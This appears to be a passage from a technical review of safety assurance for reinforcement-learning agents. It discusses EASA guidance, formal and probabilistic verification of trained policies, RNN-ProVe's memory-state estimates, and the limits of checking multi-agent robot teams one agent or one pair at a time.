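In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día reported in *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) that the proposal covers systems that assist or collaborate with people, and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised and unsupervised systems usually learn from a data set that engineers can inspect in advance. Reinforcement-learning agents generate much of their data by acting, so engineers would also have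 to examine the simulator, the reward and the training partners.

EASA's guidance on machine learning treats explainability as one topic among several. The others include *learning assurance*, which concerns evidence that the developers trained and tested the system properly, and the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance on the use of ML in Aviation?* lists a similar set of topics from the first version, namely trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation. An explanation should therefore accompany the test results in a case for approval, not replace them.

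For the warehouse, the rule "yield to a loaded robot" could help with each of the other parts. It shows that the operational design domain has to specify which robots carry shelves in which direction, and that the tests have to include meetings between two empty robots. It might also justify somewhat more confidence before testing, which is the *b* in Littlewood and Strigini's formula. But the rule may be wrong, and there is no accepted way to convert it into hours of failure-free running.

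The rule is also useful for monitoring after installation. Engineers can count meetings between two empty robots and send one of the pair into a recess before they block each other. Without the rule, they would probably count standoffs and learn of the problem only once robots were stuck. If meetings between empty robots come to make up 1% of all meetings, the monitor has a 95% chance of recording at least one within 300 meetings, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n bound.

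## Formal and probabilistic verification of trained policies

Passing many tests cannot rule out a failure in a situation that the tests did not cover. *Formal verification* is meant to rule out such failures by proving a statement about every input in a defined set, tested or not. It can show, for example, that a robot never drives forward when its distance sensor reads between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. If the statement is false, many verification tools return an input that violates it, which an engineer can use to replay the failure.

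Marzari and colleagues distinguish three kinds of check on a trained policy:

| Check | Question | Assumptions about the environment | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Can any input in this set produce an unsafe action? | None about how the environment responds | Exponential in the size of the network, in the worst case |
| Multi-step | Can any run from these starting states reach an unsafe state? | A known model of how the environment responds, or a cautious approximation | Also rises steeply with the length of the run and the number of states |
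| Mapping | Which inputs in this set produce an unsafe action? | None about how the environment responds | Exponential in the network's depth and number of inputs, in the worst case |

### Checking one decision

In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. Its network gives a score *y* to each of three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. The set X contains the sensor readings for this position, plus every reading that sensor noise could turn them into. The robot passes if

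max(y_left(x), y_right(x)) > y_forward(x) for every x in X

X contains too many readings to test one by one, so some tools encode the network and the negation of the property as constraints and search for an input that satisfies them all. Others compute bounds on the scores.

Suppose a sensor signal *s* gets stronger as the obstacle gets closer, and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A very small network scores turning left as 3s and driving forward as 2s + 0.6. The score for left is then between 2.7 and 3.3, and the score for forward is between 2.4 and 2.8. Left always scores at least 0.3 higher, but the ranges don't show this because they overlap. They overlap because the calculation ignores that both scores depend on the same signal.

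Splitting the range at 1.0 solves it. In the lower half, left scores at least 2.7 and forward at most 2.6. In the upper half, left scores at least 3.0 and forward at most 2.8. But with 20 sensor readings, halving the range of each one produces more than a million pieces to check. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Faster tools still help in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that compares their speed and the size of the problems they can handle.

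A single-step proof needs no model of the warehouse, but it covers only one decision. A robot that always turns left at an obstacle passes this check even if the turn takes it into a shelf.

### Checking whole runs

For a multi-step check, the engineer names a set of starting states X₀ and a set of unsafe states U, such as collisions. The policy passes if

sₜ is not in U, for every starting state s₀ in X₀ and every time t ≥ 0

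The tool now needs a model of where each action leads. If the engineers know a robot's movement only to within 5 centimetres per step, the uncertainty can reach a metre in every direction after 20 steps. The set of possible positions may then include a shelf that the real robot would never touch, which makes the proof fail.

When the number of states is finite, a tool can follow the policy through every state the policy can reach. COOL-MC did this with the three bridges, and Gross and Spieker (2025) also do it in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Adding agents quickly makes this impractical. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations of positions.

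Aircraft collision avoidance shows why whole runs matter. ACAS Xu issues turn commands to help an unmanned aircraft avoid other aircraft, and an early prototype stored its rules in 45 neural networks. Researchers had mostly checked single-step properties of these networks, such as whether they command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead worked backwards from near collisions to see whether any permitted starting state led to one. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that flies straight.

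Even under these favourable conditions, they usually found a near collision within a minute of computing time. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. Random testing was much less effective. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged about 17 near collisions when both aircraft flew at the same altitude. When their relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none.

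Bak and Tran proved a modified version of the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The modified version rounds its inputs to a fixed grid before they reach the networks, which leaves a finite number of inputs to check. The proof took 32 minutes. An engineer who wanted to rely on it would have to install the rounding as well.

### Mapping the unsafe inputs

If a policy fails a check, the engineer needs to know whether it fails at one odd reading or across a whole range of them. The third kind of check looks for the complete set of failures:

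Γ = {x in X : the policy's action at x is unsafe}

Such a map could show engineers where to collect more training data or when to hand control to a simpler program. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation. In one aircraft task reported by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods took between 0.3 and 12.8 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe region. That is probably enough to guide retraining, but a simpler program that took over only inside the mapped region would miss the remaining tenth.

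The size of the region is also not a failure rate, because the policy may meet some inputs far more often than others.

### Agents with memory

These checks become harder when a policy has memory. A *recurrent* network carries a list of numbers, called its memory state, from one step to the next, and its action depends on both this state and the current observation. A verification tool therefore has to cover every memory state the robot could be in when it reaches the obstacle.

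Many earlier tools calculate a separate range for each number in the list, which allows combinations that never occur. For instance, one number might be high after the robot has seen a shelf on its left, and another after it has seen one on its right. If the warehouse has no aisle with shelves on both sides, the two numbers are never high together, but the tool may still report a failure for that combination.

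RNN-ProVe, which Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce, tries to learn which memory states are *feasible*, meaning that they can really occur. It has four steps:

1. Throughout training, record the situations the agent reaches and its memory state in each.
2. Train a classifier to judge whether a given memory state can occur in a given situation.
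3. Choose a situation to check, draw memory states at random, and keep those the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy with each accepted memory state, and calculate the share that produce the unwanted action.

Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on agents that cross a grid with obstacles and see only the neighbouring cells, where the unwanted action was one that leads to a collision. They also tested it on pairs of agents that have to push a large box together, where the unwanted action was failing to push when in position in front of the box. They trained ten policies for each task and drew a million memory states per check.

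| Task | Accepted memory states | Share producing the unwanted action | Error in percentage points | Range at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 grid | 127,359 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 0.42% to 2.42% |
| Navigation, 8×8 grid | 110,293 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 12.32% to 14.42% |
| Navigation, 16×16 grid | 127,015 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 0% to 3.40% |
| Box pushing, 10×10 grid | 41,061 | 1.18% | 1.76 | 0% to 2.94% |
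| Box pushing, 20×20 grid | 65,027 | 1.73% | 2.12 | 0% to 3.85% |

The 8×8 grid result is clear evidence of a problem because the whole range is far above zero. Both ranges for box pushing include zero, so they are compatible with agents that never fail to push and with agents that fail to push from about 3% or 4% of their memory states. Marzari and Marchesini describe the rate in the 16×16 grid as below 1%, but its range extends to 3.40%.

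A range can include zero even when the method found memory states that produced the wrong action, because the classifier sometimes accepts memory states that cannot occur. The failures found may therefore not be real. An engineer could check a suspected failure by looking for an actual sequence of observations that leads to that memory state.

Filtering with the classifier reduced the estimate for the 4×4 grid from 23.87% to 1.42%. Without the classifier, the estimate for the 8×8 grid was 21.24%. The 4×4 grid was small enough for the researchers to identify the feasible memory states exactly, and a slower method that used them gave 1.44%. On the 8×8 grid, the slower method took over 17 minutes, compared with 0.02 seconds for RNN-ProVe, and on the 16×16 grid it did not finish within 45 minutes.

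### Where the error comes from

The error in the table is a sum of three parts:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

Here ê is the classifier's measured error rate, ε_clf is the uncertainty in that measurement, and ε_ver is the uncertainty from checking only a sample of memory states. Both uncertainties come from Hoeffding's inequality. On the 8×8 grid, the classifier was wrong 0.01% of the time and the two uncertainties are about 0.52 percentage points each, for a total of about 1.05 percentage points.

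Larger samples shrink the last two parts but not the first. For one of the agents in the 20×20 grid, the classifier was wrong 0.77% of the time, so no number of samples could bring the error below 0.77 points. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare failures need very large samples. Reducing the error to 0.01 points would take about 300 million accepted memory states and an almost perfect classifier.

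The published error may also be too small when the classifier rejects most candidates. In the 20×20 grid, it accepted 65,027 out of a million. If it misclassified 0.77% of all candidates, up to 7,700 of the accepted memory states, or about 12%, could be impossible, but the formula adds only 0.77 percentage points for this.

### A share of memory states

The 13.37% is a share of feasible memory states, so it doesn't measure how often the agent collides, or even how often it chooses badly when it visits a cell. RNN-ProVe weights every accepted memory state equally, but some may arise in almost every episode and others in one episode in a million. The training records also include clumsy routes the agent took while exploring, which the finished policy may seldom take.

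The failures were also concentrated in particular cells near obstacles. To turn the result into a failure rate, an engineer would need to know how often the agent reaches each of those cells in use, and with which memory state. A high share is still a useful warning of a weakness that average returns did not reveal. If noise or a push sends the agent along an unusual route, it may reach one of these cells with a memory state that leads it to make the wrong choice.

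### When every agent passes and the team fails

For teams, Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately. The team passes if no agent has a feasible memory state that produces its own unwanted action. The team's score is the highest share for any one agent. Checking agents separately reduces computation because the tool doesn't have to check combinations of memory states.

The score can be too low even for box pushing, where the task fails if either agent fails. Suppose each agent fails to push from 1% of its memory states, and all memory states are equally likely. The team's score is then 1%. The box fails to move in 1% of cases if the agents always fail together, but in 2% if they never fail together. With ten agents, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

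Checking each policy separately can also miss a failure. For example, two warehouse robots may be on opposite sides of an empty cell at a junction. The property to verify for each robot is that it never drives into an occupied cell. Both robots may drive forward because the cell is empty. A tool could prove that each robot obeys the property for every observation and memory state, and they could still collide in the cell.

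Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a case with the same structure, in which one of four combinations of actions is unsafe. Separate checks are enough only if every combination of individually permitted actions is safe:

A₁ × A₂ ⊆ S

A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions permitted to the first and second robots, and S is the set of safe combinations of their actions. At the junction, each robot may drive forward or wait, so A₁ × A₂ includes the case where both drive forward and collide. An engineer could permit only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, but then both robots would wait forever.

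Adalat and colleagues avoid this by giving agents duties that they can rely on each other to fulfil. If robot 2 has a duty to wait, robot 1 may drive forward, and all the remaining combinations of actions are safe. Their system enforces these duties by blocking other actions while the agents run, so it does not prove that an unmodified policy is safe. But engineers could check whether a trained policy fulfils similar duties. The duties would have to make exactly one robot give way whenever two meet. A duty to yield to a loaded robot would not be enough, because neither robot would yield when both are empty.

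Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, train agents from the start to meet individual requirements that together guarantee the team's success. They assume that an idle agent does not interfere with the others. This is true in their example game, where agents can share a cell, but not in a corridor one robot wide.

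Marzari and colleagues leave open when checking each agent individually is enough to guarantee a team's safety. They also ask how a check should handle coordination that depends on the agents' memories. Suppose the two robots at the junction have learned to take turns, and each drives forward if it remembers the other going last. Either robot can have that memory, but normally they can't both have it at once. Separate lists of each robot's feasible memory states don't record which states can occur together, so they can't be used to determine whether the robots can collide.

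### Checking agents together

One compromise is to check the agents in pairs. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) calculates the relative positions from which two agents' policies could make them collide at the next step. If the agents are already colliding in every such position, then two agents that start apart will still be apart after each step, however long the run.

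The method requires a known linear model of how the agents move, bounds on sensor error, and networks made of piecewise-linear units. Dong and colleagues tried it on two networks that closely imitated a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, and could not prove them safe. The method flagged a region in which one agent was below and to the right of the other, including positions where no collision had occurred in two million simulations. The researchers count these positions as dangers that sampling missed, but some may be safe and flagged only because the method uses an approximation.

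Even if the proof fails, the map is useful during operation. The agents can check in about 1.4 milliseconds whether their current positions are outside the flagged region. If they are, the agents cannot collide at the next step.

In a separate test with up to ten agents, checking each pair took between 200 and 322 seconds. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so checking them one after another would take up to about four hours. Checking pairs is enough for collisions, since any collision involves at least two agents, but it can miss other kinds of failure. For example, three robots can block each other in a ring, each waiting for the next to move, even though no two of them would block each other alone.

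Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, also work with pairs, but they verify decision trees that copy the networks. Their simulated drones exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal calculated a collision probability for each pair of trees and added these up. For five drones, the total was 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%.

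That figure describes the trees. Farooq and Iqbal also derive a limit for the networks, based on the 2.1% of decisions on which the two disagree and an episode of 200 steps:

P(collision) ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

The researchers acknowledge that this limit is useless, because a probability can never exceed 1. Their evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from simulation rather than the proof. They ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of the episodes.

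Errors also add up across pairs of drones. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each pair's probability could be off by 0.08 percentage points, because they had to model the other drones from a limited number of recordings. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total could be off by 1.68 percentage points. This possible error alone is larger than the 1% limit, although they describe the result as still well below it.

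Writing down a team property can be difficult too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the usual format for stating properties could refer to only one network at a time.

### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof about the whole team can still concern the wrong property. Suppose the engineers prove that no two robots in the corridor ever touch. Two robots that block each other without touching satisfy this property. To rule out such a standoff, the engineers would also have to prove that both robots leave the corridor within, say, a minute.

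Defining the right set of inputs is harder still. Engineers can write down a range of readings for a distance sensor, but for a camera they would need a mathematical definition of every image that shows a robot ahead, which nobody has. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the most common substitute is a small region around each training example. In the corridor, such a set would contain no loaded robots from the west, so a proof based on it would not cover them.

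The verified model may also differ from the system in use. Verification tools usually analyse an idealised network that calculates with perfect precision, whereas real computers round their results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depended on how the computer rounded, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this.

Finally, the conditions that a result depends on may change. Farooq and Iqbal assume that the drones start at random positions across the grid, and they warn that drones starting in a cluster could be less safe. In the warehouse, the engineers might prove that every meeting ends with both robots out of the corridor if the robot from the east is loaded and the robot from the west is empty. The proof would remain correct after the second dock opened, but three-quarters of the meetings would no longer satisfy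 its assumption.
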